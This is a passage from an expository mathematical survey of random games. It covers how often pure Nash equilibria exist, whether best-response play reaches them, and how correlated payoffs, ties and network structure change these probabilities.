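For three players, the equation is η = e^(2(η − 1)), and its solution is about 0.203. The cube of this is 0.0084, so about one equilibrium in 120 is isolated. The process stops at once if none of the equilibrium's neighbours wins another line. This has probability e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025, and accounts for nearly a third of the isolated equilibria.

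The number of isolated equilibria and the number of other equilibria tend to independent Poisson variables with means p and 1 − p. A game is connected if it has no isolated equilibrium and at least one other. Among games with a pure equilibrium, the connected share therefore tends to

e⁻ᵖ(1 − e^(−(1 − p)))/(1 − e⁻¹).

With p = 0.0084 this is 0.987, which leaves about 1.3% of games unconnected.

| Players | Extinction probability for one line | Probability that an equilibrium is isolated | Limiting share of games with an equilibrium that are not connected |
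|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.0084 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.000013 | 0.00002 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.000000003 | 0.000000005 |

The 1.3% for three players includes two kinds of game. In about 0.8% of games with an equilibrium, at least one equilibrium is isolated and at least one is not. Every profile can still reach some equilibrium, so these games are weakly acyclic. In the other 0.5%, all the equilibria are isolated, so play that gets onto a good cycle can never reach one.

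Two-player games behave in the opposite way. With n = 2, each line has one child on average, and a branching process with this mean always dies out. The formula gives p = 1, so every equilibrium would be isolated. The theorem covers only three or more players, but this result agrees with the two-player case. Nearly every large two-player game has a cycle and therefore a trap, so among games with an equilibrium, the share that are connected tends to zero.

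The two-player result depends on the players choosing best responses. Johnston and colleagues cite a theorem by Ben Amiet, Andrea Collevecchio and Kais Hamza about players who may switch to any better strategy, not just the best one. Among two-player games with a pure equilibrium, the share in which such moves can lead from every profile to an equilibrium tends to 1 as k grows.

Neither the theorem for many players nor the one for many strategies covers every way in which n and k can grow. Johnston and colleagues combine the methods of both to show that the connected share tends to 1 as the number of players grows, whatever the number of strategies, though with a less precise bound on the failure probability.

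### Games without an equilibrium have one giant trap

The same lemmas apply to large games that have no pure equilibrium. In such a game, every profile has an outgoing arrow, so with high probability play can reach a good cycle from every profile. Play can also move from any good cycle to any other. The set of all profiles that play can reach from the good cycles is a trap, because no best response leads out of it and play can return to a good cycle from anywhere in it. It is the only trap, because play can reach it from every profile in the game.

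This conclusion follows from the lemmas on many-strategy games with three or more players, rather than from a separate theorem about games without equilibria. The lemmas can be applied to games without equilibria alone because such games make up more than a third of all large games, so a failure probability that vanishes among all games also vanishes among them. The lemmas about well-connected profiles give the same result for games with many players and few strategies.

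If the next player to move is chosen at random, play is certain to enter the trap eventually from any starting profile and then keep returning to every profile in it. A two-player game without an equilibrium may instead have several traps.

With two or three strategies and many players, the trap contains every profile that has an incoming arrow. With two strategies, that is all but one profile on average. With many strategies, the trap contains a small share of the profiles, but still a huge number of them. For three players, the branching process estimate is about 2.4k² of the k³ profiles. There are 3k² lines, and the winner of a line should belong to the trap if the line's family survives, which happens with probability 0.797. With 100 strategies each, the trap would have roughly 24,000 of the million profiles.

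Most large games with a pure equilibrium contain the same kind of giant set of profiles that can all reach one another, but best responses also lead out of it to an equilibrium, so play is not trapped there. Long cycles are therefore present whether or not an equilibrium exists. When one does, play can usually reach it by a route that includes these cycles.

### How long is the longest cycle?

Karelas and colleagues showed that the longest cycle has length of order √k, but only for two-player games. Neither paper by Johnston and colleagues determines this length for games with three or more players.

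The slices do give a lower bound on the length of the longest cycle. The probability that a two-player game has a cycle of order x√k or more falls roughly like e^(−x²), and a game with n players has kⁿ⁻² independent slices for players 1 and 2. The longest cycle in any of these slices therefore has an order of about √((n − 2)k log k) when k is large, which exceeds the two-player length by a factor that grows with k. For three players with 10,000 strategies each, the longest cycle across the slices of all three pairs of players typically has an order of roughly 270, compared with an average of about 55 in a single two-player game. Cycles in which three or more players move may be much longer.

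## How the answer changes with correlated or tied payoffs

The baseline model assumes that the players' payoffs at a profile are independent of one another and that no player is ever indifferent between two strategies. The limit of 1/e depends on both assumptions. If either fails even slightly, the probability that a large game has no pure equilibrium can go to 0 or 1, although some changes that look more drastic leave the limit at 1/e.

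### Opposed interests

A pure equilibrium of a zero-sum game is called a saddle point because Row's payoff there is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row. In 1957, Goldman worked out how often saddle points occur when Row's payoffs are independent draws from a continuous distribution.

A cell is a saddle point if its payoff is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row. This depends on the ranking of 2k − 1 payoffs: the cell's own, the k − 1 others in its column and the k − 1 others in its row. All (2k − 1)! rankings are equally likely. The cell is a saddle point when the other column payoffs are all lower than its own and the other row payoffs are all higher. Each of these two groups can be ordered in (k − 1)! ways, so the probability is [(k − 1)!]²/(2k − 1)!.

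A generic zero-sum game never has two saddle points. They could not share a line, so suppose they are in different rows and columns. The cell in the first one's row and the second one's column is higher than the first and lower than the second, so the second must be higher than the first. The cell at the other crossing shows in the same way that the first must be higher than the second, which is a contradiction. The probabilities for the k² cells therefore simply add up:

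P(N = 1) = (k!)²/(2k − 1)!.

This probability is 2/3 with two strategies per player, 0.3 with three and about 0.0001 with ten. In large games, adding one strategy for each player divides it by nearly four.

If Row has m strategies and Column has K, the same argument gives a saddle point with probability m!K!/(m + K − 1)!. Cook (2020), in *Large matrices rarely have saddlepoints*, checked this by drawing 10,000 random four-by-three matrices. The formula gives exactly 1/5 for that size, and 19.97% of the matrices had a saddle point. When Column has only two strategies, the formula becomes 2/(m + 1), which tends to zero as m grows. With independent payoffs, at least three quarters of m-by-2 games have a pure equilibrium.

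A saddle point is the median of the 2k − 1 payoffs in its row and column. Cover (1966) notes in *The Probability That a Random Game Is Unfair* that, as earlier authors had observed, the value of a random zero-sum game with a saddle point is therefore distributed like the median of 2k − 1 independent draws. If the players' payoffs are instead independent of each other, each player's equilibrium payoff is distributed like the highest of k draws.

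### Shared interests

Common-interest games, in which both players receive the same payoff at every profile, are potential games, so each has at least one pure equilibrium. A profile is an equilibrium if its payoff is the highest in its row and column together. Each of the 2k − 1 payoffs there is equally likely to be the highest, so

E[N] = k²/(2k − 1).

The average number of equilibria is 4/3 with two strategies per player, 1.8 with three and about 5.3 with ten. Karelas and colleagues note that when the number of strategies per player, k, is large, the number of equilibria is approximately normal with mean k/2 and standard deviation √(k/8). A game with 100 strategies per player therefore has about 50 equilibria, give or take three or four.

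The same reasoning works for more players. A profile is an equilibrium if its payoff is higher than those of all its n(k − 1) neighbours, so the average number of equilibria is kⁿ/(1 + n(k − 1)). This equals 1/δ, where δ is again the share of all profiles made up by one profile and its neighbours. A game with ten players and two strategies each has about 93 equilibria on average.

### Partly correlated payoffs

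Scarsini and Rinott studied the cases between these extremes. In one version of their model, the payoffs at each profile are jointly normal, with the same correlation ρ between every pair of players, and payoffs at different profiles are independent. With two players, ρ = −1 gives zero-sum games, ρ = 0 the baseline model and ρ = 1 common-interest games. With n players, ρ cannot be below −1/(n − 1), because many players' payoffs cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another.

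The result, as Amiet and colleagues state it, depends only on the sign of the correlation. As the game grows:

- If ρ is negative, the number of pure equilibria tends to zero, so nearly all large games have none.
- If ρ is zero, the number has the familiar Poisson limit with mean 1.
- If ρ is positive, the number grows without bound and, suitably rescaled, is approximately normal.

A rough calculation for two players shows why the switch happens at zero. The highest of k standard normal draws is usually close to t = √(2 log k), and a single draw exceeds this level with probability of about 1/k. At an equilibrium, both players' payoffs must be about this high. Two normal variables with correlation ρ both exceed t with probability of about e^(−t²/(1 + ρ)), which is k^(−2/(1 + ρ)). Multiplying by the k² profiles gives

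E[N] ≈ k^(2ρ/(1 + ρ)),

apart from constants and powers of log k. The exponent has the same sign as ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the average number of equilibria grows roughly like k^(2/3), and with a correlation of −0.5 it shrinks roughly like 1/k². Correlation matters so much because equilibria depend on extreme payoffs. Even a weak correlation greatly changes how often two very high payoffs occur together.

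The calculation also implies that correlation changes the number of equilibria much more than their payoffs. *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games*, a 1999 paper using methods from statistical physics, likewise reports that the average number of pure equilibria rises with the correlation, but their typical payoff is the same to leading order for every correlation above −1.

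In games of moderate size, the change around ρ = 0 is gradual. For two players with two strategies each, the average number of pure equilibria is exactly 1 + (2/π) arcsin(ρ/2), which rises from 2/3 for zero-sum games to 4/3 for common-interest games. With 1,000 strategies each, the average is about 2.6 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.32 at ρ = −0.1. At least 68% of games at ρ = −0.1 therefore have no pure equilibrium, because the share of games that have one cannot exceed the average number per game.

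### Payoffs that sometimes coincide

Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2024), in *Best-response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, connect the baseline model to common-interest games in a different way. They start with independent payoffs and then, independently at each profile, replace Column's payoff with Row's with probability p. Setting p = 0 gives the baseline model, and p = 1 gives a common-interest game.

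Suppose the two payoffs at a profile coincide. Row compares this number with k − 1 other payoffs in the column, and Column compares it with k − 1 other payoffs in the row. These are 2k − 2 independent draws whether or not payoffs coincide elsewhere, so the profile is an equilibrium with probability 1/(2k − 1). If the two payoffs do not coincide, the probability is 1/k², as in the baseline model. Therefore

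E[N] = p·k²/(2k − 1) + (1 − p).

For any fixed p above zero, the average number of equilibria grows like pk/2. Mimun and colleagues bound the second moment to show that most games have close to this number. Two profiles in different rows and columns affect each other only through the two cells where their lines cross, so the fluctuations are small compared with the mean. The probability of no equilibrium therefore tends to zero. With 1,000 strategies per player, the average rises from 1 to about 6 when payoffs coincide at 1% of profiles.

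Even rarer coincidences can matter. If p = c/k for a constant c, the average number of equilibria tends to 1 + c/2. The factorial moments show that the limiting distribution is again Poisson, because the few crossing cells almost never contain a coincidence. The probability of no equilibrium therefore tends to e^(−1 − c/2). With 1,000 strategies and a coincidence at one profile in 500, c is 2 and this probability is about 14%, compared with 37% in the baseline model.

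Coinciding payoffs also help players find an equilibrium. Mimun and colleagues prove that if two players take turns best-responding from a fixed starting profile, the probability that they reach a pure equilibrium tends to 1 for every fixed p above zero, whereas it tends to 0 in the baseline model.

A player who moves chooses the highest of k payoffs. With probability p, the opponent gets the same payoff at the new profile, and it has roughly an even chance of exceeding the opponent's k − 1 alternatives. Each move therefore has at least about a p/2 chance of reaching an equilibrium, and play usually stops after a number of moves comparable to 2/p. If play met no equilibrium, it would take about √k moves to return to an earlier strategy and close a cycle. For large k, play nearly always reaches an equilibrium long before that.

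The theorem also holds if p shrinks as k grows, provided it shrinks more slowly than any negative power of k. If p is 1/√k, for example, a large game has about √k/2 equilibria, but the theorem does not establish whether play reaches one. When p is 1, the average number of moves players need tends to e − 1, or about 1.72.

### Symmetric and antisymmetric games

A relation between payoffs at different profiles has a much weaker effect. In a symmetric game, where Column's payoff at (i, j) equals Row's at (j, i), the two players' payoffs at the same profile are independent except on the diagonal, where both players use the same strategy number and get the same payoff.

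A diagonal profile (i, i) is an equilibrium if strategy i is a best response to itself, which has probability 1/k. There are k such profiles, so the average number of diagonal equilibria is 1. Off the diagonal, (i, j) is an equilibrium exactly when (j, i) is. There are k(k − 1)/2 of these mirror pairs, and each is a pair of equilibria with probability 1/k², so the average number of equilibrium pairs is (k − 1)/(2k), which tends to 1/2 as k grows. Each such pair contributes two equilibria, so the average total is 2 − 1/k.

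In the limit, the number of diagonal equilibria and the number of pairs are independent Poisson variables with means 1 and 1/2. Karelas and colleagues credit this limit to work by Stanford published in 1996. The probability that a large symmetric game has no pure equilibrium therefore tends to

e⁻¹ × e^(−1/2) = e^(−3/2) ≈ 0.223.

Small symmetric games lack an equilibrium even less often. Every generic symmetric game with two strategies per player has one. With three strategies, two games in 27 have none, and with ten strategies, 18.6% have none.

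In an antisymmetric game, where Column's payoff at (i, j) is the negative of Row's at (j, i), no diagonal profile can be an equilibrium, because Row's payoff there would have to be both the highest and the lowest in its column. An off-diagonal profile (i, j) is an equilibrium if Row's payoff there is the highest in column j and Row's payoff at (j, i) is the lowest in column i. These conditions involve different columns, so both hold with probability 1/k². There are k(k − 1) off-diagonal profiles, so the average number of equilibria is 1 − 1/k.

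Karelas and colleagues prove that the number of pure equilibria in antisymmetric games tends to a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Half of two-by-two antisymmetric games have no pure equilibrium, but this share tends to 1/e as the games grow, just as with independent payoffs. Zero-sum games behave differently because the players' payoffs are opposed at every profile, whereas in antisymmetric games they are opposed only on the diagonal, which makes up a vanishing share of the table.

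| Payoffs | Average number of pure equilibria, 10 strategies each | Large games | Limiting probability of no pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 0.0001 | tends to 0 | 1 |
| Antisymmetric | 0.9 | tends to 1 | 0.368 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 0.368 |
| Symmetric | 1.9 | tends to 2 | 0.223 |
| Common-interest | 5.3 | grows like k/2 | 0 |

### Ties with many players

Ties make pure equilibria more common because an indifferent player has no reason to switch strategies. Amiet and colleagues study games with n players and two strategies each, in which all payoffs are independent draws from one distribution that can produce ties. The probability a that two draws are equal is 1/2 when payoffs are 0 or 1 with equal probability.

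A player wants to leave a profile only if the alternative is strictly better, which has probability (1 − a)/2. The player is therefore content to stay with probability (1 + a)/2. The n players compare separate pairs of payoffs, so all of them are content with probability ((1 + a)/2)ⁿ. Multiplying by the 2ⁿ profiles gives

E[N] = (1 + a)ⁿ.

The average number of pure equilibria is 1 when there are no ties and grows exponentially with the number of players when there are. Ten players with fair coin-toss payoffs have about 58 pure equilibria on average, and 15 players have about 438.

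Amiet and colleagues also prove a central limit theorem. If a is positive, the quantity

(N − (1 + a)ⁿ)/(1 + a)^(n/2)

approaches a standard normal variable, so the fluctuations are about the square root of the mean. The error in the normal approximation is at most a constant times n·max((1 + a)/2, 1/√(1 + a))ⁿ, where the constant depends on a. This shrinks exponentially for every a strictly between 0 and 1. Martin Raič had obtained a similar theorem in 2003 by another method.

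For ten players with coin-toss payoffs, N has a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of about 7. By Chebyshev's inequality, fewer than 2% of these games have no pure equilibrium, and the share tends to zero as players are added.

Even rare ties greatly increase the average number of equilibria if there are enough players. With 100 players and a tie probability of 1%, the average is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. Ties between neighbouring equilibria are still rare enough for the Chen–Stein argument to hold, so the number of equilibria is approximately Poisson with this mean. The probability of no equilibrium is then about e^(−2.7), or 7%.

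The additional equilibria are fragile. An equilibrium is strict if every player would lose by deviating, and the average number of strict equilibria is (1 − a)ⁿ, which tends to zero. In the ten-player coin-toss game, this average is about 0.001, so in nearly all of the 58 equilibria at least one player could switch without lowering their payoff. Whether ties help therefore depends on whether indifferent players can be expected not to switch.

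Ties also make some equilibria noticeably better than others. Quattropani and Scarsini study the average payoff across players in games with many players. Without ties, all the equilibria of a game, if it has any, have nearly the same average payoff. With ties, there are exponentially many equilibria, and almost all of them still have nearly the same average payoff, but a few are much better or worse. The average payoffs at the best and worst equilibria approach two different limits.

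### Ties with many strategies

In *On the number of pure Nash equilibria in random n-person games*, Kultti, Salonen and Vartiainen (2010) question whether ties should have probability zero. They find it unnatural to choose payoffs from an infinite set when everything else in the game is finite. In their main model, each payoff is equally likely to be any of a finite number of levels, and the number of levels may grow with the number of strategies.

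The result depends on the number of strategies per payoff level, which we call r. If r tends to a positive constant as k grows, the number of best responses on a line has an average of r/(1 − e^(−r)) in the limit. This exceeds 1 because several strategies may share the highest payoff. A profile is then a best response for a given player with probability of about r/(k(1 − e^(−r))), and the players' payoffs are independent. If all n players have the same r, the kⁿ profiles contain on average

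[r/(1 − e^(−r))]ⁿ

pure equilibria in the limit. Kultti and colleagues prove that their number is approximately Poisson with this mean. Two equilibria can now share a line, but in large games this is so rare that it does not affect the limit.

| Strategies per payoff level | Average number of pure equilibria, two players | Probability of no pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 0.368 |
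| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.331 |
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.199 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 5.35 | 0.005 |

The baseline model is the limit in which there are far more payoff levels than strategies. With ten times as many levels as strategies, the probability of no equilibrium is already close to 1/e. When the two numbers are equal, as with 100 strategies and whole-number payoffs from 1 to 100, the probability is only about 8%.

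Kultti and colleagues also consider drawing the best responses directly, with every non-empty set of strategies equally likely to be a player's best responses to each combination of the others' strategies. When k is large, a given strategy belongs to such a set with probability close to 1/2. The game then has roughly (k/2)ⁿ equilibria, and the probability of having none tends to 0, whereas it tends to 1/e when every strict ranking of the profiles is equally likely. Both distributions are uniform, so the answer depends on which one "a random game" refers to.

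### Games with only two payoffs

In a win-lose game, every payoff is 1 or 0. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues, 2025) studies such games with two players and k strategies each, where each payoff is independently 1 with probability p.

If wins are fairly common, some profile probably gives both players a win, and any such profile is an equilibrium. The k² profiles are independent, so

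P(N = 0) ≤ (1 − p²)^(k²) ≤ e^(−p²k²).

If wins are very rare, equilibria arise for the opposite reason. Suppose each player has a strategy against which the other can never win. When both play these strategies, neither can gain by switching, so the profile is an equilibrium. A given strategy has this property with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which is about e^(−pk) for small p. Each player has k strategies, so if pk stays bounded as k grows, both players almost certainly have such a strategy.

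Together, these bounds cover every value of p, so the probability that a large win-lose game has no pure equilibrium tends to zero however p varies with k. With 100 strategies per player and p = 0.05, the first bound is about 10⁻¹¹. With p = 0.01, the first bound is only 0.37, but the second is about 10⁻²⁰.

Collevecchio and colleagues still need mixed equilibria for intermediate values of p, because they want an algorithm that is fast on average. If their search for simple equilibria fails, they use the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a general method whose running time can grow like 2.598ᵏ, so the search must fail rarely enough to keep the average running time low. Searching only for pure equilibria fails rarely enough when p is at least about 0.977/√k or at most about 0.385/k. Between these values, the bounds on the probability of finding no pure equilibrium still tend to zero, but not always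 fast enough.

### Increasing best responses

Best responses can also follow a pattern when payoffs are independent and free of ties. In many economic models, strategies have a natural order, such as prices from low to high, and each player's best response rises or stays the same when the opponent's strategy rises. Satoru Takahashi studied two-player random games with this property in 2008. Quattropani and Scarsini report that this property greatly increases the expected number of pure equilibria.

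Every such game has at least one pure equilibrium. Suppose Row starts at the lowest strategy, Column plays a best response to it, and Row then plays a best response to Column's choice. Row's new strategy is at least as high as the old one, so repeating these two steps never lowers Row's strategy. Since there are only k strategies, Row must eventually stop moving, and the players are then at a pure equilibrium. The same argument from any other starting strategy shows that Row's strategies always move in one direction, so these games have no best-response cycles.

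In the baseline model, all combinations of best responses are equally likely. If we keep only the games in which both players' best responses never decrease, all the remaining combinations are still equally likely, and counting them gives

E[N] = C(4k − 2, 2k − 1)/(2·C(2k − 1, k)²).

Games with increasing best responses in this sense have an average of 10/9 pure equilibria with two strategies per player, about 2.1 with ten and about 6.3 with 100. The average grows like 0.63√k, where k is the number of strategies per player. These games are too rare to affect the 1/e limit for the baseline model. With ten strategies per player, they make up fewer than one in ten billion baseline games.

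## Random games in which each player depends on only a few others

In the baseline model, every player's payoff depends on what everyone else does. But in a large market or a town, most people's choices affect only a few others. Michael Kearns, Michael Littman and Satinder Singh introduced graphical games in 2001 to describe such situations. The players are the points of a network, and each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and those of their neighbours. In this section, a player's neighbours are the players linked to them, rather than profiles.

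We draw such a game at random by fixing the network and picking a best response independently for each player and each combination of their neighbours' strategies. If a player has d neighbours with two strategies each, we draw 2ᵈ best responses for that player. If all players are neighbours of each other, this is the baseline model.

The expected number of pure equilibria is 1 on every network. As in the baseline model, players have separate payoff tables, so each of the kⁿ profiles is an equilibrium with probability 1/kⁿ. But the network changes how the profiles depend on one another. If each of a player's neighbours takes the same action in two profiles, the player has the same best response in both, even if the profiles differ everywhere else. Equilibria therefore tend to occur in groups, and if a few games have many equilibria, most games must have none.

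### Separate pairs

Suppose n players form n/2 separate pairs and each player has two strategies. Each pair plays a random two-by-two game, which has no pure equilibrium with probability 1/8, one with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/8. The whole game is at an equilibrium exactly when every pair is, so the number of pure equilibria, N, is the product of the numbers of pure equilibria in the pairs' games. If even one pair's game has no pure equilibrium, as in matching pennies, the product is zero. The probability that the whole game has a pure equilibrium is therefore (7/8)^(n/2).

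The numbers for different pairs are independent and each has mean 1, so their product also has mean 1. As the number of players grows, fewer games have an equilibrium, but those that do have more of them:

| Players | Games with a pure equilibrium | Average number in those games |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 1.14 |
| 10 | 51% | 1.95 |
| 20 | 26% | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0.13% | 794 |

In the baseline model, the expected number of ordered pairs of different equilibria is below 1, which keeps P(N = 0) below 1/2. Here the expected number is (5/4)^(n/2) − 1, or about 8.3 for twenty players, so the same argument no longer limits P(N = 0).

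A pure equilibrium is less likely when players have more strategies. A random two-player game with ten strategies per player has one with probability 0.672, so the probability that ten separate pairs all have one is about 2%.

### Disputes that nobody else can settle

Most networks do not split into pairs, but two players in a larger network can still play as if no one else affected them. On a ring, for example, neighbours a and b each have one other neighbour. Suppose that, whatever those other neighbours do, a wants to match b's action and b wants to differ from a's. Then one of the two wants to switch at every profile, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

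Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel (2011), in *Connectivity and Equilibrium in Random Games*, call this "indifferent matching pennies". It is a local certificate of non-existence because two players' payoff tables are enough to confirm that the game has no pure equilibrium.

On a ring, a has four best responses, one for each combination of strategies of b and a's other neighbour, and b also has four. The probability that all eight are as required is 1/256. The players can also have the opposite roles, which doubles the probability to 1/128. If each player has d neighbours and the two have none in common, the probability is 2/4^(2ᵈ).

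| Neighbours of each player | Probability that a given linked pair is a certificate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1/128 |
| 3 | 1/32,768 |
| 4 | about 1 in 2 billion |

Pairs with no player in common depend on different payoff tables, so they are certificates independently of one another. Suppose the network contains m links, no two of which share a player, and each link joins players with at most d neighbours. If each linked pair is a certificate with probability at least q, an equilibrium exists with probability at most (1 − q)ᵐ. When every player has at least one neighbour and at most d, m grows in proportion to the number of players, n, so the chance of an equilibrium is exponentially small in n.

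The 2011 paper uses q = (1/8)^(2^(2d−2)). Its proof includes one factor of 1/8 for each combination of the other neighbours' strategies. This treats the resulting two-player games as independent, but they share entries of the payoff tables. Ismaili, Bampis and colleagues (2014), in *How the Number of Strategies Impacts the Likelihood of Equilibria*, report this as a small flaw and give a corrected proof from Daskalakis and coauthors, with q = (1/4)^(2ᵈ). The conclusion still holds, and the corrected bound is stronger for two or more neighbours, with q rising from 1/4,096 to 1/256 on a ring.

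Deciding whether a network game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete even when no player has more than three neighbours, so no known method is fast on every such game. But in a large random game on a network with few neighbours per player, a search through the linked pairs will, with high probability, quickly find a certificate that no equilibrium exists.

If everyone else keeps their strategies fixed, a and b cycle through the same four profiles as in matching pennies. In a baseline game with many players, a bystander's move can end such a cycle by changing which strategies the two players prefer. Here, a bystander's move only takes play to another copy of the same cycle. A certificate therefore rules out an equilibrium anywhere in the game, although it involves only two players. A long cycle can pass through many strategies of many players without ruling out an equilibrium, and nearly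 every large two-player game with a pure equilibrium also has a long cycle.

### Random networks

Daskalakis and coauthors also draw the network itself at random. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 possible links is present independently with probability p, so a player has about np neighbours on average. Each player has two strategies. As links are added, the chance of a pure equilibrium falls from 1 to nearly 0 and then rises again to about 63%:

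| Average number of neighbours, np | Probability of a pure equilibrium in large games |
|---|---|
| at most c/n, for a constant c | at least e^(−c/2) in the limit |
| much larger than 1/n, but below 0.5 log n by a margin that grows without limit | tends to 0 |
| between about 0.5 log n and 2 log n | not settled by the theorems |
| at least (2 + ε) log n, for a fixed ε > 0 | tends to 1 − 1/e |

If no players are linked, each has one best strategy, and the game has exactly one equilibrium. When np is c/n, the whole network has only about c/2 links, and the chance that it has none is e^(−c/2). The proof gives a better lower bound on the chance of an equilibrium, e^(−c/16), because links in such a sparse network almost never share a player, and only one linked pair in eight plays matching pennies.

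The probability of an equilibrium already tends to zero when the number of links in the whole network grows without limit but most players still have no neighbours. For p up to 1/n, this probability is at most exp(−c′n²p) for some positive constant c′, so it is exponentially small in the number of links.

The expected number of pure equilibria is always 1, so one cannot prove that none exists by showing that this number tends to zero, as one can in most problems with many random constraints. Daskalakis and colleagues look for certificates that no equilibrium exists. In a sparse random network, the easiest to find are isolated pairs, whose members have no neighbours except each other. There are about n(np/2)e^(−2np) such pairs on average. With a million players and three neighbours each on average, there are about 3,700 isolated pairs, of which about 465 play matching pennies, a game with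 no pure equilibrium.

The isolated pairs are slightly dependent, since a link in one place affects which players can be isolated elsewhere. The proof therefore reveals the network one player at a time. If that player has exactly one neighbour, and the neighbour has no others, the proof checks whether the two play matching pennies. It then removes the players examined and any neighbours revealed, and continues until half the players are left. Each step has some minimum chance of finding a certificate, whatever happened in earlier steps.

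The average number of isolated pairs grows with n as long as np stays below 0.5 log n, which explains the first threshold. Above that threshold, this kind of certificate disappears. The paper leaves open whether other small groups of players still prevent equilibria there.

### Why enough neighbours restore the Poisson limit

For networks with more links, the proof uses the Chen–Stein method. Whether one profile is an equilibrium can depend on whether another is only if some player's neighbours each play the same action in both profiles. For two profiles picked at random, this happens to a given player with probability about e^(−np/2). The average number of such players is therefore about n·e^(−np/2), which tends to zero if np exceeds 2 log n by a fixed proportion. Most pairs of profiles are then independent, as in the baseline model.

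The method also has to rule out groups of equilibria close together. Suppose one profile is an equilibrium, and let a set S of players switch. Every player with a neighbour in S now faces a different combination of strategies and has a fresh best response, which agrees with their current strategy with probability 1/2. If S has at least α neighbours per member, the new profile is an equilibrium with probability at most 2^(−α|S|), where |S| is the number of players in S. Adding this up over all sets gives at most

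(1 + 2^(−α))ⁿ − 1

other equilibria on average. With α = (1 + ε) log₂ n, this is about n^(−ε), which tends to zero.

Daskalakis and colleagues turn this calculation into a theorem about fixed networks. If every set of up to about n/α players has at least α neighbours per member, where α = (1 + ε) log₂ n for a constant ε > 0, then the number of equilibria is approximately Poisson with mean 1. Separate pairs fail this condition as badly as possible, because when both members of a pair switch, the payoffs of players outside the pair don't change.

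### Networks with the same number of links

Whether a random game is likely to have a pure Nash equilibrium depends on more than the average number of neighbours. A path and a star both have n − 1 links, but *The Impact of Network Topology on Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* (Dilkina, Gomes and Sabharwal, 2007) finds opposite results for them when each player has two strategies.

On a path of n players, an equilibrium exists with probability at most (63/64)ⁿ⁻¹, which tends to zero as n grows. The true probability falls much faster. With 50 players the bound is 46%, but only about 4% of the simulated games had an equilibrium. In any network, adding a player linked to only one existing player never raises the probability, so a tree that contains a long path is no more likely to have an equilibrium than the path alone.

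In a star, each outer player's only neighbour is the central player. Together, the outer players act like one player whose strategies are the combinations of theirs. The star is therefore equivalent to a two-player game in which one player has two strategies and the other has very many, and the probability of an equilibrium tends to 3/4. The star has no certificates of the kind found on a path because the central player is unlikely to have a strategy that is best whatever the other players do.

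The argument extends to m central players, each a neighbour of every outer player. If everyone has k strategies, the central players have M = kᵐ strategy combinations. The probability of an equilibrium tends to 1 − (1 − 1/M)ᴹ, as in Powers's result, provided the outer players sufficiently outnumber the central ones.

In a network where every buyer is a neighbour of every seller but not of other buyers, the buyers together act like one player and the sellers like another. The game is therefore also equivalent to a two-player game, and the probability of an equilibrium tends to 1 − 1/e as both groups grow.

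Dilkina and colleagues also simulated connected random networks with up to 80 players. The share of games with an equilibrium was already close to 63% when players had six neighbours on average. For 80 players, six lies between the two thresholds, 0.5 log n (about 2.2) and 2 log n (about 8.8). This suggests that the share can approach 63% with far fewer neighbours than the theorem requires, although the simulations left out disconnected networks, where isolated pairs occur.

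### When influence runs one way

In all the networks so far, if a affects b, then b affects a. *Fixed points of Boolean networks with sparse connections* (Marcus, Turner and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of on–off switches in which influence usually runs only one way. Each switch follows a random rule that depends on C other switches on average. If we treat the switches as players and the rules as their best responses, a fixed point (a state in which no switch changes) is a pure equilibrium.

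The mean number of fixed points is again 1. As *Random Boolean Networks* (2007) points out, a few networks may have many fixed points while most have none. But for C below 2, the probability that a fixed point exists tends to √(1 − C/2) as n grows, which is about 71% when C is 1. This model lets a switch depend on itself, whereas a player's best response cannot depend on the player's own action. Excluding self-dependence multiplies the limit by e^(C/4), which raises it to about 91% when C is 1.

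The formula comes from short rings of influence, in which each switch affects the next and the last affects the first. Once the switches outside the ring have settled, each switch in it copies the one before, reverses it, or ignores it. If none ignores it, the ring has no stable setting when the number of reversals is odd, and two when it is even. Matching pennies is a two-player ring with no stable setting, because one player copies and the other reverses.

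When influence is one-way, there are on average Cˡ/l rings of length l, a number that does not grow with n. Each ring has probability 1/2ˡ⁺¹ of having no equilibrium. When links are mutual, every link is a ring of length two, so a larger network has more rings and more chances for one to have no equilibrium. Large sparse networks with mutual links therefore almost never have an equilibrium, while those with one-way links often do.

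As C approaches 2, the mean stays at 1 while the chance of a fixed point falls to zero. Above 2, Marcus and colleagues obtain the second moment, E[N²], but not the full distribution. At C = 3 the second moment is about 5.3. Since P(N > 0) is at least E[N]²/E[N²], at least about 19% of large networks with C = 3 have a fixed point.

### More strategies on the same network

Most of this work gives each player two strategies, but the 2014 paper by Ismaili and colleagues fixes the network and lets the number of strategies grow. If the network is connected, the distribution of the number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, even on a path or a ring. As players have more strategies, a change by one player is less likely to leave the others' best responses unchanged. The result does not apply to separate pairs of players, because they do not form a connected network.

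For a ring, the relative error in the probability 1 − 1/e is at most

n/k² + 2(cosh(n/k) − 1),

which is roughly (n² + n)/k² when k is much larger than n. The bound therefore needs more strategies as players are added. In simulations of 20-player rings, 33% of games had an equilibrium with six strategies per player and 58% with eighteen. For a six-by-six grid with sixteen strategies per player, the theory puts the probability between 58.9% and 67.6%.

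The Poisson limit as n grows also requires fewer neighbours when players have more strategies. If each player has k strategies, every set of players needs a little over log n/log k (log₂ n when k = 2) neighbours per member. For 1,000 players, this is about ten neighbours per member with two strategies and about three with ten.

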